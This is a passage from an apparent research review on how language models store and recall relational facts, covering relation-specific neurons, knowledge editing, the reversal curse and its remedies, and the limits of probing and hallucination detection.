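The exchange did little damage except for largest cities. For athletes, even the entity lens, which had no information about the relation, worked almost as well. So although W_r · s looks like multiplication, for sports and positions it behaves much like the name column in the invented table, with b_r as the relation column. The lens did worse for countries, where both questions ask for a city and a general list of associations helps less in choosing between Canberra and Sydney. Questions about Quill and Hask would probably be more like the country questions, since "who reported it?" and "who was guilty?" both ask for a person.

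### Parts that respond to the relation

Relations can have their own components even if the maps are partly additive. In *On Relation-Specific Neurons in Large Language Models*, Liu, Chen and colleagues (2025) looked for neurons (individual units inside MLP blocks) that distinguish prompts about one relation from prompts about others. For each of 12 relations, they switched off the 3,000 neurons that did this best, out of 835,584 in Llama-2 7B. Accuracy fell for most relations, even on 50 facts about subjects they hadn't used to find the neurons. Switching off 3,000 random neurons had little effect.

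Accuracy never fell to zero, with one exception in the 13B model, so the models don't rely only on these neurons to retrieve the facts. Many of the neurons are also used for more than one relation. The sets for "father" and "mother" share 2,053 neurons, whereas two random sets of that size would share about 11. Some of the overlap may come from using many of the same people for both relations. But switching off the "father" neurons also made answers about mothers worse, which suggests that some of them deal with parents in general.

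This shows that the model has machinery for a relation, but not that it connects the right people. A neuron that raises the score of every plausible father would pass the test, and so would a neuron that helps the model understand the word "father" in the question.

Agarwal (2026), in *Relation Before Entity*, copied the activation at the last token of a prompt about Japan's language into a prompt about France's capital. With copying in the middle layers, the model often answered "French", applying the relation from the first prompt to the subject of the second. At the best layer in each of four small models, the relation transferred this way 79% to 86% of the time, while the model gave the first prompt's answer (here, "Japanese") at most 11% of the time. At the last position, the relation began to determine the answer 10 to 16 layers before the subject did.

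The relation is therefore partly separate from the subject, and the model can use it with another subject. But simply adding the two effects would also produce "French", because the copied activation makes languages more likely and "France" makes French things more likely. The prompts covered countries, chemical elements and word forms. Repeating the experiment with two scandals and reversed roles would distinguish addition from a real combination of case and role.

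*Tracing Relational Knowledge Recall in Large Language Models* (Popovič and Färber, 2026) used natural sentences, including one in which the Bollywood actor Jackie Shroff's wife is the mother of Tiger Shroff. A probe on the attention heads' outputs just before the second name identified which of five relations was involved about 90% of the time. When limited to what the heads read from the end of the first name, it was still right about 65% of the time, compared with 20% for guessing. This is consistent with heads reading different things from a name for different relations. But relations also tend to involve different kinds of subjects, so the probe may partly have detected the kind of subject.

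### Changing one fact about a person

Knowledge editing, which changes some of a model's weights so that it gives a new answer about one fact, is another way to test whether the model stores separate relational facts. If it does, an edit should be able to change one fact without disturbing the others. *The Anatomy of an Edit* (2026) describes tests based on giving the musician Prince a different sibling. The model's answer about the sibling's profession should then change too, and it should name the new sibling when asked about "Prince Rogers Nelson", his full name. Unrelated facts about Prince should stay the same.

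When one fact in a model is edited, it isn't always obvious which other facts should change. *Revisiting Ripple Effects in Knowledge Editing through Pressure-Aware Joint Neighborhood Optimization* (2026) gives the example of replacing the president of the United States, which requires changing the First Lady but not the capital or the currency.

Editing one fact often changes a model's answers about others. *Relation Also Knows* (2024) reports that after ROME, a widely used method that changes MLP weights, edited one fact about the footballer Marco Reus, the model's answers about his wife and other relationships also became related to Britain. *Revealing and Mitigating Over-Attention in Knowledge Editing* (2025) reports that an edited model tends to give the new answer even to unrelated questions, as in "The color of Eiffel Tower is New York", and this can happen after a single edit.

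Additive recall predicts this sort of mistake. In the invented table, an editor could make the model answer that Jordan plays tennis by having his name add 6 to "tennis". "Tennis" would then beat "basketball" on the sport question by 9 to 8, and "America" would still win the country question by 7 to 6. If the editor made the name add 8 instead, "tennis" would also win the country question, by 8 to 7.

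Editing a fact also tends not to change its inverse. *Evaluating the Reversal Curse in Model Editing* (2023) found that most editing methods had serious deficiencies when tested on the edited fact in reverse. If an edit changes what the model retrieves from Quill's name, it may not affect the answer to a question that mentions only Hask. Models often fail to learn the inverse from ordinary training too.

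The failure may depend on how a model represents relations. *Bilinear representation mitigates reversal curse and enables consistent model editing* (2025) links consistent edits to a structure that multiplies the subject, the relation and the object together:

score = sᵀ M_r o

Here s and o are the vectors for the subject and object, and M_r is a matrix for the relation. The transpose of M_r gives the score for the inverse relation. In such a model, changing M_r or one of the vectors affects the fact in both directions.

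Editing is an imperfect test of what training stored. Geva and colleagues cite earlier work in which researchers changed a fact by editing weights outside the place where it seemed to be stored. Chughtai and colleagues mention the suspicion that ROME, an editing method, merely adds a "loud" fact. The way an edit spreads may therefore reflect the editing method more than the original fact. But the method leaves most of the model unchanged, including many of the heads that read from the name. If those heads pass on "New York" when the question is about color, they evidently don't filter by relation well enough to stop a strong association.

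Correcting a false account of someone's role would be harder than changing one answer. For Hood, an editor would have had to remove the claims that he was guilty and went to prison, add that he reported the bribes, and leave the facts about his employer and the scandal unchanged. *Related Knowledge Perturbation Matters* (2025) notes that most work on editing changes only one relation per subject and may miss how several edits to the same subject interfere with each other.

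### Whether the whole fact has to be in one place

A model's answers can respect a relation even when no single component holds the whole fact. In additive recall, no head contains the fact that Michael Jordan plays basketball, but this doesn't mean the model has only associations. In an example from Chughtai and colleagues, a system adds 1 if a number is even, adds 1 if it is divisible by 3, and subtracts 1.5. The total is positive only for multiples of 6, although no part of the system tests for divisibility by 6.

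The parts must still be able to produce the right answer in every case the model might face. Separate contributions from the name and the relation are enough for an athlete with one sport, but not for two people who exchange roles. Failing to find a single "Quill reported Hask" component would not show whether a model can handle that exchange. It would be more useful to measure how much each name's contribution changes when the role in the question changes.

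*Geometric Factual Recall in Transformers* (2026) suggests that a model could learn such a combination. It is a theoretical study of subjects, such as people, who each have several relations. According to Rohweder and colleagues' summary, each subject's vector in this account is a mixture of its attributes, and a small MLP selects one according to the relation. This selection could distinguish the reporter from the culprit in both invented scandals. However, the analysis covers a one-layer model and relations such as birthplace and occupation, where the answer is not another person who could have held the same role.

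## Why a fact learned in one direction often fails in the other

Researchers who study recall usually give a language model a person's name and ask for something about them, such as Michael Jordan's sport. A user may instead have a film or a crime in mind and want the name of the person connected to it. A model that has learned a fact in one order often can't recall it in the other, a problem called a reversal failure or the reversal curse.

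### Invented celebrities and real parents

Berglund, Tong and colleagues named the problem in *The Reversal Curse* (2023). They made up 30 facts stated with a celebrity's name first, such as "Daphne Barrington is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'", and 30 about other celebrities stated with the description first, such as "The composer of 'Abyssal Melodies' is Uriah Hawthorne". They wrote each fact in 30 wordings that kept the same order, fine-tuned OpenAI's GPT-3 on these sentences, and then asked it about the celebrities in new wordings.

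| Order in training | Question in the same order | Question in the reverse order |
|---|---|---|
| Name, then description | 50.0% | 0.0% |
| Description, then name | 96.7% | 0.1% |

The 50% partly reflects strict marking, because a whole description is harder to reproduce exactly than a name. The zeros are more surprising. A model that fails to give the right name might still assign it a slightly higher probability than other names, so the researchers compared its probability with that of a random name from the training data. They found no significant difference in any of 12 fine-tuned models of four sizes. More data didn't help, and neither did adding facts about other celebrities in both orders.

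The models could do the logic. When the prompt contained the sentence, GPT-3 reversed it correctly nearly every time, even in its smallest version.

To test this on real people, Berglund and colleagues asked GPT-4 for the parents of 1,000 popular celebrities. It named the right parent 79% of the time, which gave 1,573 parent-child pairs. When they gave it the parent and asked for the child, it succeeded for only 33% of these pairs, even though one correct answer in ten attempts counted as success. For example, it could identify Mary Lee Pfeiffer as Tom Cruise's mother but couldn't name him when asked who her son was.

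This second experiment is weaker evidence. It used only pairs for which GPT-4 had already named the parent correctly when given the child, so the selection creates part of the gap. Nobody outside OpenAI knows how often the training text mentions these parents before their children. GPT-4 may also have learned to withhold information about private people, though Llama models without such training showed a similar gap.

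Fine-tuning on a few dozen invented facts is also quite unlike pre-training. But Berglund and colleagues cite Grosse and others, who estimated which pre-training examples most affected the outputs of models with up to 52 billion parameters. Examples that matched the order of the question had far more influence than those in the reverse order.

### Why the failure counts against plain association too

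These results suggest that models don't only learn which words go together. Co-occurrence is symmetric, so a model that had learned only this should also succeed in reverse. If Daphne Barrington's name made her film more likely, the film would make her name more likely by the same factor, and a model asked who directed the film would give her name a higher probability than a random celebrity's. In the experiment, her name was no more likely than the celebrity's.

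The result is equally hard to explain if the model had a single record of the fact, like a row in a database, that it could look up from either end. The result fits a link that runs only from the name to the description. This link could be a relational fact that the model can reach only through its subject, or an association that doesn't specify Barrington's part in the film.

### Left-to-right order

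The simplest explanation is that next-token prediction trains only one direction. Jeon, Shin and colleagues (2026), in *A Theoretical Analysis of Why Masked Diffusion Models Mitigate the Reversal Curse*, work this out for a transformer with one layer. Let Y(B | A) be a stored number for how strongly the word A, as input, supports the word B as output. When the model trains on a sentence in which B follows A, one step of training makes these changes:

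change in Y(B | A) = step size × attention to A × (1 − p(B))

change in Y(A | B) = 0

Here p(B) is the probability the model already gives B. The first number keeps growing until the model predicts B with near certainty. The second number never changes, because the model hasn't read B when it makes the prediction, so the error can't change what the model predicts after B. If a model with a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens starts by giving every token equal probability, the probability of A given B stays at 1 in 50,000 however long it trains. That matches the flat probabilities for the invented celebrities.

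Unlike this example, ordinary text often presents the names in both orders. An article that opens with "Quill reported Hask" will probably mention Quill again after Hask, which also trains the other direction. The problem should therefore be worst for facts that appear only a few times. Golovneva, Allen-Zhu and colleagues (2024) argue in *Reverse Training to Nurse the Reversal Curse* that even trillions of tokens will always include many such facts, because a few things appear very often in text and most appear rarely.

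A model could also fail because it hasn't learned that "father" and "son" are inverse relations. Zhu and colleagues designed their experiment with invented families to separate this from the effect of order. For most people, the training text gave both "A is the father of B" and "B is the son of A", but for the test families it gave only one of the two. The researchers then asked two kinds of question about a sentence like "A is the father of B":

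- "Who is the son of A?" needs the inverse word but keeps the trained order, from A to B. At the best settings, the models got more than 95% of such questions right.
- "Who is the father of B?" repeats the word from the training text but goes from B to A. Accuracy was far lower, and in the main test of remembered facts about people it peaked at around 50%.

Changing the order hurt performance just as much for relations such as "friend", which have no separate inverse word to learn. There was almost no gap for facts about people's jobs, which the training text gave in both orders. A diffusion model, which fills in masked words instead of reading left to right, also showed no gap when trained on the same data. Zhu and colleagues caution that their training method for this model was immature and that only the absence of a gap is informative.

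This is good evidence that order matters, but weaker evidence that the models' answers depended on the meaning of "son". If the text mentions only one of a father's relatives, a link from the father's name to the son's would be enough to produce the right answer to the first question, and it would produce the same answer if the question said "nephew".

*Delving into the Reversal Curse* (2024) proposes, as a related cause, that models tend to recall facts by starting from a name in the question, so a question with only a description gives them a poor starting point. This would explain why models more easily answer questions that name the celebrity "Daphne Barrington" than questions that mention only "the director of 'A Journey Through Time'". It explains less about facts that connect two people, because questions in either direction contain a name.

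### Left-to-right models that can reverse facts

Order can't be the whole explanation, because Wang and Sun (2025), in *Is the Reversal Curse a Binding Problem?*, trained ordinary left-to-right transformers that can reverse facts. Their first experiment used a single symbol with its own vector, rather than a name, for each person or other entity. Each of six relations and their inverses also had its own symbol and vector. Wang and Sun trained the models on facts about one group of entities in both directions and facts about a second group in only one, then tested whether the models could complete the missing direction for the second group.

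They scored the models by mean reciprocal rank, which gives 1 point if the right answer comes first, 1/2 if second, 1/3 if third, and so on. Models with 1 to 18 layers averaged between 0.81 and 0.98. Then the researchers gave each entity a two-token name, like a first name and a surname, and let ten entities share each first name and each surname. Reversal accuracy fell to 0.0% at every model depth.

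Wang and Sun suggest two reasons why names make such a difference. One is that a model may not represent a person consistently. When it learns "Quill reported Hask", it has to predict Hask's name, and it forms its representation of him in its upper layers. When someone asks "Who reported Hask?", the name is part of the input, and the model represents him in its lower layers. Training doesn't force the two representations to match, so whatever the model learned while predicting Hask's name may be unavailable when the name is in the input.

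The other reason is interference between people with similar names. Let a and b be a model's vectors for two people, and let α and β be the patterns of activity that their names produce inside an MLP block. If the loss is L and the step size is η, one training step changes the first person's vector by

Δa = −η |α|² ∂L/∂a − η (α · β) ∂L/∂b

The first term is the correction for the first person. The second is a correction for the other person, which carries over to the first person in proportion to α · β, the overlap between the two patterns.

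Suppose "Mara Quill" produces the pattern (1, 1, 0) and "Mara Lind" produces (1, 0, 1), where the first neuron responds to "Mara". The overlap is 1, and the squared length of each pattern is 2. Training on an article about Lind therefore changes Quill's vector in the same direction as Lind's, but half as much. If the article reports that Lind went to prison, the model also partly associates prison with Quill. Later training on Quill can undo this, but there may be little text about her. Wang and Sun measured the effect on reversal, not on confusion between people, so whether this leads chatbots to confuse people with similar names is an open question.

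They tested both explanations by changing the model. To make representations consistent, they had it predict the vector for the next person or thing rather than the tokens of the name. This model could reverse facts, but it got worse as it became deeper and as more people shared a name. In the deeper versions, performance could fall almost to zero when 20 people shared each first name and each surname. Making the model wider helped a little. Replacing part of it with a memory layer, which can give each full name a nearly separate entry, helped much more, but only when the model also predicted vectors.

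The design isn't ready for ordinary text. The researchers had to know in advance where in the model each person's vector would form, and the memory layer works only if every person has exactly one name. If a text also called Mara Quill "the engineer", she would get two entries, and two women named Mara Quill would share one.

The binding account and the order account fit together fairly well. Left-to-right training on names doesn't teach the reverse direction unless something connects the person being read with the person being predicted. In the experiment without names, the models could learn that connection from the facts they saw in both directions.

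### Teaching the model to predict the name

Most remedies train the model in the missing direction. Golovneva and colleagues train on every text twice, once forwards and once backwards, keeping names intact so that "Mara Quill" doesn't become "Quill Mara". Rewording the text can also help, as Referencing text did with the invented capitals.

Changing the training task is another option. An early comparison in *An Analysis and Mitigation of the Reversal Curse* (2023) found that GLM, a model trained to fill in blanks, scored about 80% on one reversal test, while Llama scored 0%. The paper's new fine-tuning method then raised Llama's score by about 70 points. This is better evidence that the task matters, because GLM and Llama also differ in other ways.

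It is less clear what these methods change inside a model. *The Illusion of Latent Generalization* (Coda-Forno, Wang and Chaudhry, 2026) compares two of them with ordinary next-token prediction. The first, masked language modelling, hides some words in a sentence and trains the model to restore them using the rest of the sentence. The second keeps left-to-right prediction but puts a copy of the sentence with a gap in it before the full version. For example, the model might be given "____ is the director of 'A Journey Through Time'" and then have to produce the whole sentence, starting with the name.

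In every dataset, the training text gave some facts in both directions and the test facts in only one. Models trained with ordinary next-token prediction scored close to 0% on the reversed test questions. This was true even for the simplest dataset, which left out only 200 of 40,000 possible sentences and so gave the model plenty of examples of how reversal works. The two masking methods did much better, but only if the hidden words sometimes included the source, the first person or thing in the sentence.

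| Dataset | Masked language modelling | Gap before the full sentence | Source never hidden |
|---|---|---|---|
| Simple artificial facts | 100% | 99.5% | 0% |
| Comparisons between nonsense words | 60.2% | 16.7% | 0% |
| Fictional celebrities | 86.4% | 45.0% | 0% |

For the last two datasets, the two methods used different models, BERT-Large and Gemma 3 4B, so the first two columns don't show which method is better. The zeros do show that a model learned to name Daphne Barrington when given the film only if training had sometimes made it predict her name. The gap method also puts the film's title before her name, so the model practices directly in the order the test uses.

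Coda-Forno and colleagues then looked for signs that a successful model uses one stored fact for both directions. They recorded activations inside the MLP blocks just before the model answered. If the two directions shared a representation, the activation for a fact should be closer to the one for its reverse than to those for other facts, but it wasn't. The same shift in activation might still turn any fact into its reverse, so they trained a linear probe to distinguish shifts between a fact and its reverse from shifts between a fact and some other fact. With the gap method, the probe couldn't distinguish reverses from unrelated facts. After masked language modelling, it mostly confused reverses with other facts about the same source.

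The models therefore seem to store each fact twice, once for each direction, which would fit the finding that editing a fact tends not to change its inverse. However, the two may look more separate than they are because the researchers examined the model's internal state just before the answer. At that point, the state should differ a good deal depending on whether the model is about to write "Daphne Barrington" or the film's title, even if it drew on the same stored fact a few layers earlier. A linear probe would also miss a more complicated mapping between the two directions, as Coda-Forno and colleagues acknowledge.

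### Success through association

Diffusion models handle reversal better than left-to-right models, seemingly because they are trained to restore hidden words. A model that has to restore A in "____ is B" learns to get from B to A. But B comes after the gap in that sentence and before it in the reversed question, "B is ____". Jeon and colleagues asked why practice with one arrangement should help with the other.

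In their one-layer diffusion model, the support that B gives to A is a product:

support for A = attention to B × Y(A | B)

In models that track position by adjusting attention according to the distance between words, as most current models do, the positions of the two words affect the attention but not the stored number, Y(A | B). Training on "____ is B" raises Y(A | B), and the model can then use the same number to answer the reversed question. In one test, reverse accuracy fell from 43.1% to 11.5% when position was added to the words themselves instead, and rose to 99.8% with a method that changes attention very little when the order is reversed.

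They also fine-tuned larger models on facts about parents and children, always with the parent first.

| Model | Type | Trained direction | Reverse direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaDA 8B | Diffusion | 76.7% | 48.3% |
| Dream 7B | Diffusion | 62.0% | 50.0% |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | Left to right | 89.9% | 0.5% |
| Qwen 3.5 4B | Left to right | 99.0% | 3.0% |

The diffusion models are clearly better at recalling a fact in the reverse direction, but Y(A | B) records only that B is evidence for A. This is an association between two words and doesn't specify how they are related. Jeon and colleagues state that their theory doesn't show that a model works out the inverse relation or checks whether a reversal is valid.

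For families this hardly matters, because if Alice is Bob's parent, "Alice" is a good answer to most questions about Bob's relatives. But with Quill and Hask, a remedy for reversal failure could make role errors more common. A diffusion model that learned from "Quill reported Hask" would have a higher Y(Quill | Hask), which helps it answer "Who reported Hask?" The higher value would also make it more likely to answer "Quill" to "Whom did Hask report?", where the right answer is someone else or nobody.

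Another study of LLaDA suggests that the form of a question can matter more than its direction. In *DiffER*, He, Wei and colleagues (2026) trained the model on sentences such as "A's parent is B", taught it to answer one form of question, and then tested it on others.

| Question | Direction | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Who is A's parent? | Trained | 92.0% |
| Whose child is A? | Trained | 24.5% |
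| Who is B's child? | Reverse | 46.7% |
| Whose parent is B? | Reverse | 24.9% |

"Whose child is A?" goes from A to B, as in training, but the model did worse on it than on "Who is B's child?" It did poorly on both questions that begin with "whose." Training covered only one form of question, so some of this may be unfamiliarity with the others. Still, anyone who tested only the first and last questions would attribute the whole gap to direction. In about 27% of the errors that He and colleagues examined, the model got only part of a name right. Their remedy includes hiding whole names at once, but for this training format it raised scores on the three harder questions by only 1 to 4 points.

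### The identity bridge

A left-to-right model can also learn to reverse some facts without seeing any of them in reverse. In *Breaking the Reversal Curse in Autoregressive Language Models via Identity Bridge*, Ma, Huang and colleagues (2026) add training sentences such as "The name of Alice is Alice", which contain no information about anyone's relationships, and prove that these are enough for a one-layer transformer to learn the reversal.

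In a small example that leaves out the relation words the proof includes, Alice's husband is Bob. Each number shows how strongly one name, as input, supports another as output.

| | Input: Alice | Input: Bob |
|---|---|---|
| Output: Alice | 1 | x |
| Output: Bob | 1 | 1 |

The sentence about Alice's husband sets the lower-left number, and the identity sentences set the two on the diagonal. No sentence sets x, which the model needs to get from Bob to Alice. Under the assumptions of the proof, however, training tends towards the solution with the smallest nuclear norm, a measure of a matrix's size that favors simple patterns. For x between 0 and 1, the nuclear norm of this table is

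√(4 + (1 − x)²)

The norm is about 2.24 if x is 0 and exactly 2 if x is 1, so the simplest solution fills in the missing link from Bob to Alice. Without the identity sentences, the diagonal would be 0 and the norm would be 1 + x, which is smallest when x is 0, so the model would have no link from Bob to Alice.

In a real language model, the plain identity sentences failed until Ma and colleagues rewrote them as questions such as "The wife of Alice's husband is?", with the answer "Alice", and repeated the original facts six times. A Llama model with a billion parameters then answered about half of the reversed questions about 100 couples, compared with almost none after ordinary training. The rewritten questions nearly reveal the answer, since they train the model to produce "Alice" after a description of her husband. This fits the finding that a model must practice predicting the source.

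Training on them also led the model to sometimes answer that Bob's wife was Bob, because their answers always repeated a name from the question. Longer names lowered reversal accuracy, from nearly 100% when the "names" were single-token numbers to 10% for three-token names such as "Catalina". That agrees with Wang and Sun's finding that names are a large part of the problem. The identity bridge doesn't show that the model has learned what "wife" means either, because x in the table is another link without a role.

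### From reversal failure to "no relational structure"

Many people take the reversal curse as evidence that language models don't represent relations at all. Spelled out, the argument runs as follows:

1. A model that has stored the relational fact (Quill, reported, Hask) can use it to answer questions from either end.
2. Models that learned such a fact in one order often can't answer from the other end.
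3. So those models haven't stored the relational fact.
4. A model that has learned something about two people, but not the relation between them, has only an association.
5. So those models have only an association, without relational structure.

The second premise is well supported for small models and for facts learned by fine-tuning, but less so for large models and well-known facts. In *Empty Shelves or Lost Keys?*, Calderon, Ben-David and colleagues (2026) tested 13 models on 2,150 facts from Wikipedia. They counted a fact as stored if the model could supply it when given the article up to that point. For the facts it had stored, GPT-5 correctly answered 82.9% of questions in the article's order and 74% of reversed ones. Its training data probably gave many of these facts in both orders, so the small gap doesn't show that GPT-5 has learned to reverse facts.

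The first premise holds for a database, where a record has no direction, but not for a transformer. A transformer's retrieval starts from the words in the question, and a fact may be in the weights even if those words don't retrieve it. Similarly, people can know a poem by heart without being able to recite it backwards. Calderon and colleagues found that when GPT-5 could reason before it answered, its gap between the two directions shrank from 9 points to 2. Reasoning gives a model no new information about the world, so many of the facts it had failed to reverse must already have been in its weights. The model might, for example, list several likely people and recall facts about each, which turns a reversed question into a series of ordinary ones.

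The same study found that reversed questions were no harder than direct ones in multiple-choice form. When the options include the right name, the model can start from that name and retrieve the fact in the direction it learned. A correct answer therefore shows that the fact is stored, which is enough to refute the first premise, but not that the model has an association from the description back to the name. Calderon and colleagues go a little too far when they conclude that models have an association in both directions and merely struggle to recall it.

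Someone could defend the premise by defining a stored fact as one the model can use in both directions. Step 3 would then follow from the definition. This is a reasonable standard for belief, since a believer should answer consistently however we put the question, and a model that fails in reverse doesn't meet it. But step 5 would no longer follow, because a model could fail to meet this standard and still have recorded who reported whom.

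Step 4 also has a problem, because the usual kind of association is symmetric and so predicts success in reverse. The failure therefore can't be evidence for that kind of association. Failing a reversal test doesn't rule out relational structure, and passing one doesn't establish it, since diffusion models can pass by using symmetric association.

A better test would keep the names in their trained order and change the role being asked about. Researchers could train a left-to-right model on "Mara Quill reported Tom Hask" and similar sentences about other invented people, then ask "Whom did Mara Quill report?" and "Mara Quill was reported by whom?" Both questions contain Quill's name and could prompt the answer "Tom Hask", so the direction of learning can't explain a difference between the answers. A model with only a one-way association would answer "Tom Hask" both times, while one that had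 stored the roles would give his name only for the first question.

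## Whether interpretability can detect a missing relation

A wrong answer may mean that a model never stored a relation, or only that the question failed to retrieve it. Interpretability researchers, who study a model's internal workings, can instead look for the relation in the model's activations. They can easily find something there that resembles a relation, but showing that a relation is absent is much harder.

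### What a probe's accuracy can hide

Suppose researchers train a probe on a model's activations at people's names to distinguish those who reported a crime from those who committed it, and the probe is right 97% of the time. The model may represent each person as a reporter or a culprit. Or the probe may have memorized a list (Quill, reporter; Hask, culprit) and use the activations only to identify the name.

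In *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, Hewitt and Liang (2019) proposed a way to measure such memorization. They trained probes to identify nouns, verbs and other parts of speech from the activations of ELMo, an early language model. They then assigned each word in the vocabulary a random label and trained the same probes to predict those labels. ELMo can't contain information about random labels, so a probe can succeed at this "control task" only by memorizing each word's label. The gap between the two accuracies is the probe's selectivity.

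| Probe | Parts of speech | Random labels | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Small neural network | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |

The two probes predict parts of speech equally well, but the neural network can memorize almost anything, so its 97.3% accuracy is weak evidence of what ELMo encodes.

*Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure* (2020) objects that these control tasks don't resemble the real task. "Love" is a noun in some sentences and a verb in others, but in the control task it always has the same label, so the best strategy is to memorize each word's label. The objection matters for roles too. When the text is in the prompt, researchers can avoid the problem by making every person the agent in half of the sentences and the patient in the rest, so that memorizing names gives only 50% accuracy. They can't do this with a stored fact, because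 Quill has only one role in the bribery case, so they have to test the probe on people who weren't in its training data.

Even then, a probe can succeed by detecting something that correlates with the role. *Beyond Decodability* (2026) gives the example of a probe for grammatical category that mainly detects which word it has been given, which is enough to predict the category. A probe for the reporter role might similarly detect engineers. Position is another likely confound, since agents usually come first in English sentences. *Chain-of-Thought Hidden States Reveal Task-Solving Directions for Direct Answers* (2026) addresses a similar problem by training a control probe on labels shuffled only among activations from the same position. A probe that beats this control must be detecting more than position.

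A probe's accuracy also depends on the size of its input, so a probe that reads 5,000 numbers may outperform one that reads 16, whatever the numbers mean. To test whether a small part of the activation is special, researchers should therefore compare it with a random subspace, meaning the same number of directions chosen at random.

### Present but unused

A probe that passes all these checks still shows only that information is present. Barez and colleagues describe a follow-up called amnesic probing, in which researchers remove the information and see whether the model's performance suffers. If h is the activation and w is the direction the probe reads, the edited activation is

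h′ = h − [(h · w) / |w|²] w

As an invented example, suppose (5, 3, 1) represents "the lawyer saved the author", where the numbers stand for the words, the construction and the role. If the probe has found the role exactly, w is (0, 0, 1) and the edit gives (5, 3, 0), which removes only the role. But if the agents in the probe's training data mostly appeared in active sentences, the probe could mix up role and construction, and w could be (0, 1, 1). The edit would then give (5, 1, −1), which changes the construction and turns the lawyer from the agent into the patient. The model would make mistakes after this edit, but not because it had lost the role.

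Even if the edit has no effect, the model may still use the information. Barez and colleagues point out that the model may have another copy or another way to reach the answer.

*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) tested whether the information a probe uses to separate true statements from false ones in Gemma 2 9B is also what the model uses. The study broke the model's activations into features, which are directions that each tend to stand for one thing. The features the probe relied on overlapped by only about 12% with those that most affected the model's own true-or-false answers. Removing features in both sets changed up to 27% of the answers, compared with 6% for the same number of features that only the probe relied on and 1% for random features.

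A relation can also be readable from a model without strongly affecting its predictions. *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models* (2026) recovered the relation between a concept and the broader one above it from all four models, but in Qwen3 14B the directions that encoded this relation only weakly controlled the model's predictions.

Probes can also miss information that a model uses. *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa* (2025) examined models that count objects in images. Probes found little information about the count in some middle-layer activations, yet replacing those activations changed the answer. A probe's failure to find Quill's role is therefore weak evidence that the model lacks it.

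### Reading whole facts from the activations

Most probes read one property at a time. Feng, Russell and Steinhardt (2024), in *Monitoring Latent World States in Language Models with Propositional Probes*, built probes that read out whole facts, such as that Greg works as a nurse. They used Tulu 2, a model with 13 billion parameters, and texts that give two people a country, a job and a favorite food each. The method has three steps:

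1. Find the relevant words. For every name, country, job and food, the researchers average the activations that go with it and subtract the average for its category. The result is a direction for that word. A token counts as "nurse" if its activation points further along the "nurse" direction than along that of any other job, and far enough to pass a threshold.
2. Score how strongly the model links each name to each country, job and food.
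3. Assign each country, job and food to the name with the highest score.

The second step relies on binding IDs, the tags that Feng and Steinhardt found on linked words. To locate the tags, the researchers moved both people's tags to the midpoint between them, so that the model could only guess who lived where. They then calculated which pairs of small changes, one to a name and one to a country, would restore the right answer. The top 50 directions from this calculation, out of 5,120, make up a matrix U, and a matrix S gives their strengths. The score is

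d(name, attribute) = nameᵀ U S² Uᵀ attribute

Swapping two names' activations along these directions made the model swap their countries in its answers, so the model uses the information the directions encode.

The table compares the probes with simply asking the model. It uses the Jaccard index, which is the number of facts in both the true list and the extracted list divided by the number in either.

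| Text | Asking the model | Propositional probes |
|---|---|---|
| Template sentences | 1.00 | 0.99 |
| Short stories | 0.98 | 0.90 |
| Stories translated into Spanish | 0.78 | 0.78 |
| Short stories, after "Always answer the opposite" | 0.48 | 0.90 |
| Spanish stories, after training to answer wrongly in Spanish | 0.00 | 0.68 |

When 50 random directions replaced the binding ones, the probes' score on template sentences fell to 0.33, the score expected from a bag of words. If a probe finds all six attributes but assigns three of them to the wrong person, its list and the correct list share three of the nine different facts they contain between them.

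The last two rows of the table suggest that a model can represent the facts correctly and still give false answers. But a model told to answer the opposite has to work out the true answer first, so this is an easier case than a chatbot that gets someone's role wrong without being told to. Gender stereotypes also affected the probes, though much less than they affected the model's answers, so some errors apparently arise when the model links people to attributes, before it starts to answer.

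Propositional probes can't yet test who reported whom. They infer the relation from the kind of word, such as "lives in" from a country or "works as" from a job. This doesn't work for "Quill reported Hask" because Quill and Hask are both names. Feng and colleagues left roles to future work. Their binding score also failed to clearly separate the second and third people when a text described three. Because the method reads facts from the prompt, it doesn't measure what the weights contain.

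### False answers that look like recall

For facts stored in a model's weights, one approach is to train a probe on the model's right and wrong answers and use it to flag new errors. In *Do LLMs Really Know What They Don't Know?*, Cheang, Chan and colleagues (2025) found that this works well for only one kind of error.

They asked LLaMA 3 8B and Mistral 7B 12,293 questions about people's fathers, mothers, spouses and dates of birth. For each wrong answer, they blocked attention to the person's name and measured how much the model's probabilities for the next token changed. Their measure was the Jensen–Shannon divergence:

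JS(P, Q) = ½ KL(P ‖ M) + ½ KL(Q ‖ M), where M = (P + Q) / 2

P and Q are the probabilities before and after the block. KL(P ‖ M), the sum of P × log(P/M) over all tokens, measures how far P is from M. The divergence is 0 if the block changes nothing.

If a wrong answer's divergence was above the average for right answers, Cheang and colleagues called it an associated hallucination, meaning that it depends on what the model has learned about the person. They called the rest unassociated. In their example of an unassociated hallucination, a model with no real knowledge of someone called Brenda Johnston gives Portland as her birthplace. LLaMA gave 3,506 right answers, 1,406 associated hallucinations and 7,381 unassociated ones.

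They then tested five error detectors. The scores below are AUROCs for LLaMA. An AUROC is the chance that a detector gives a random wrong answer a higher error score than a random right one, so 0.5 is no better than guessing.

| What the detector uses | Associated hallucinations | Unassociated hallucinations |
|---|---|---|
| Activation at the last token | 0.69 | 0.93 |
| Activation at the person's name | 0.65 | 0.91 |
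| Attention from the last token to the name | 0.58 | 0.92 |
| Probability of the answer | 0.49 | 0.86 |
| Wikipedia page views for the person | 0.48 | 0.87 |

Asking the model the same question five times and checking whether its answers agree gave a similar contrast, 0.62 against 0.84. Cheang and colleagues conclude that the activations mainly reflect whether the model is recalling something about the person, not whether what it recalls is true. This fits the earlier finding that subject heads extract facts about a person largely regardless of the question. If the link between Quill's name and the bribery case leads a model to say that she went to prison, that answer would probably be hard for a detector to distinguish from a true one.

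Training the model to decline such questions ran into the same difficulty. After training on 1,000 unassociated hallucinations and 1,000 correct answers, LLaMA refused 82% of new questions that had led to unassociated hallucinations. After equivalent training on associated hallucinations, it refused only 33% of new questions that had led to associated ones. The model trained on unassociated hallucinations was also no more likely to refuse questions that had led to associated hallucinations (28%) than questions it had answered correctly (29.5%).

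The type of error varies with fame. For people with the fewest page views, 94% of all answers were unassociated hallucinations and 1% were associated. For people with the most, 34% were unassociated and 14% were associated. A false claim about a famous person is therefore more likely to be an associated hallucination, which is hard to detect.

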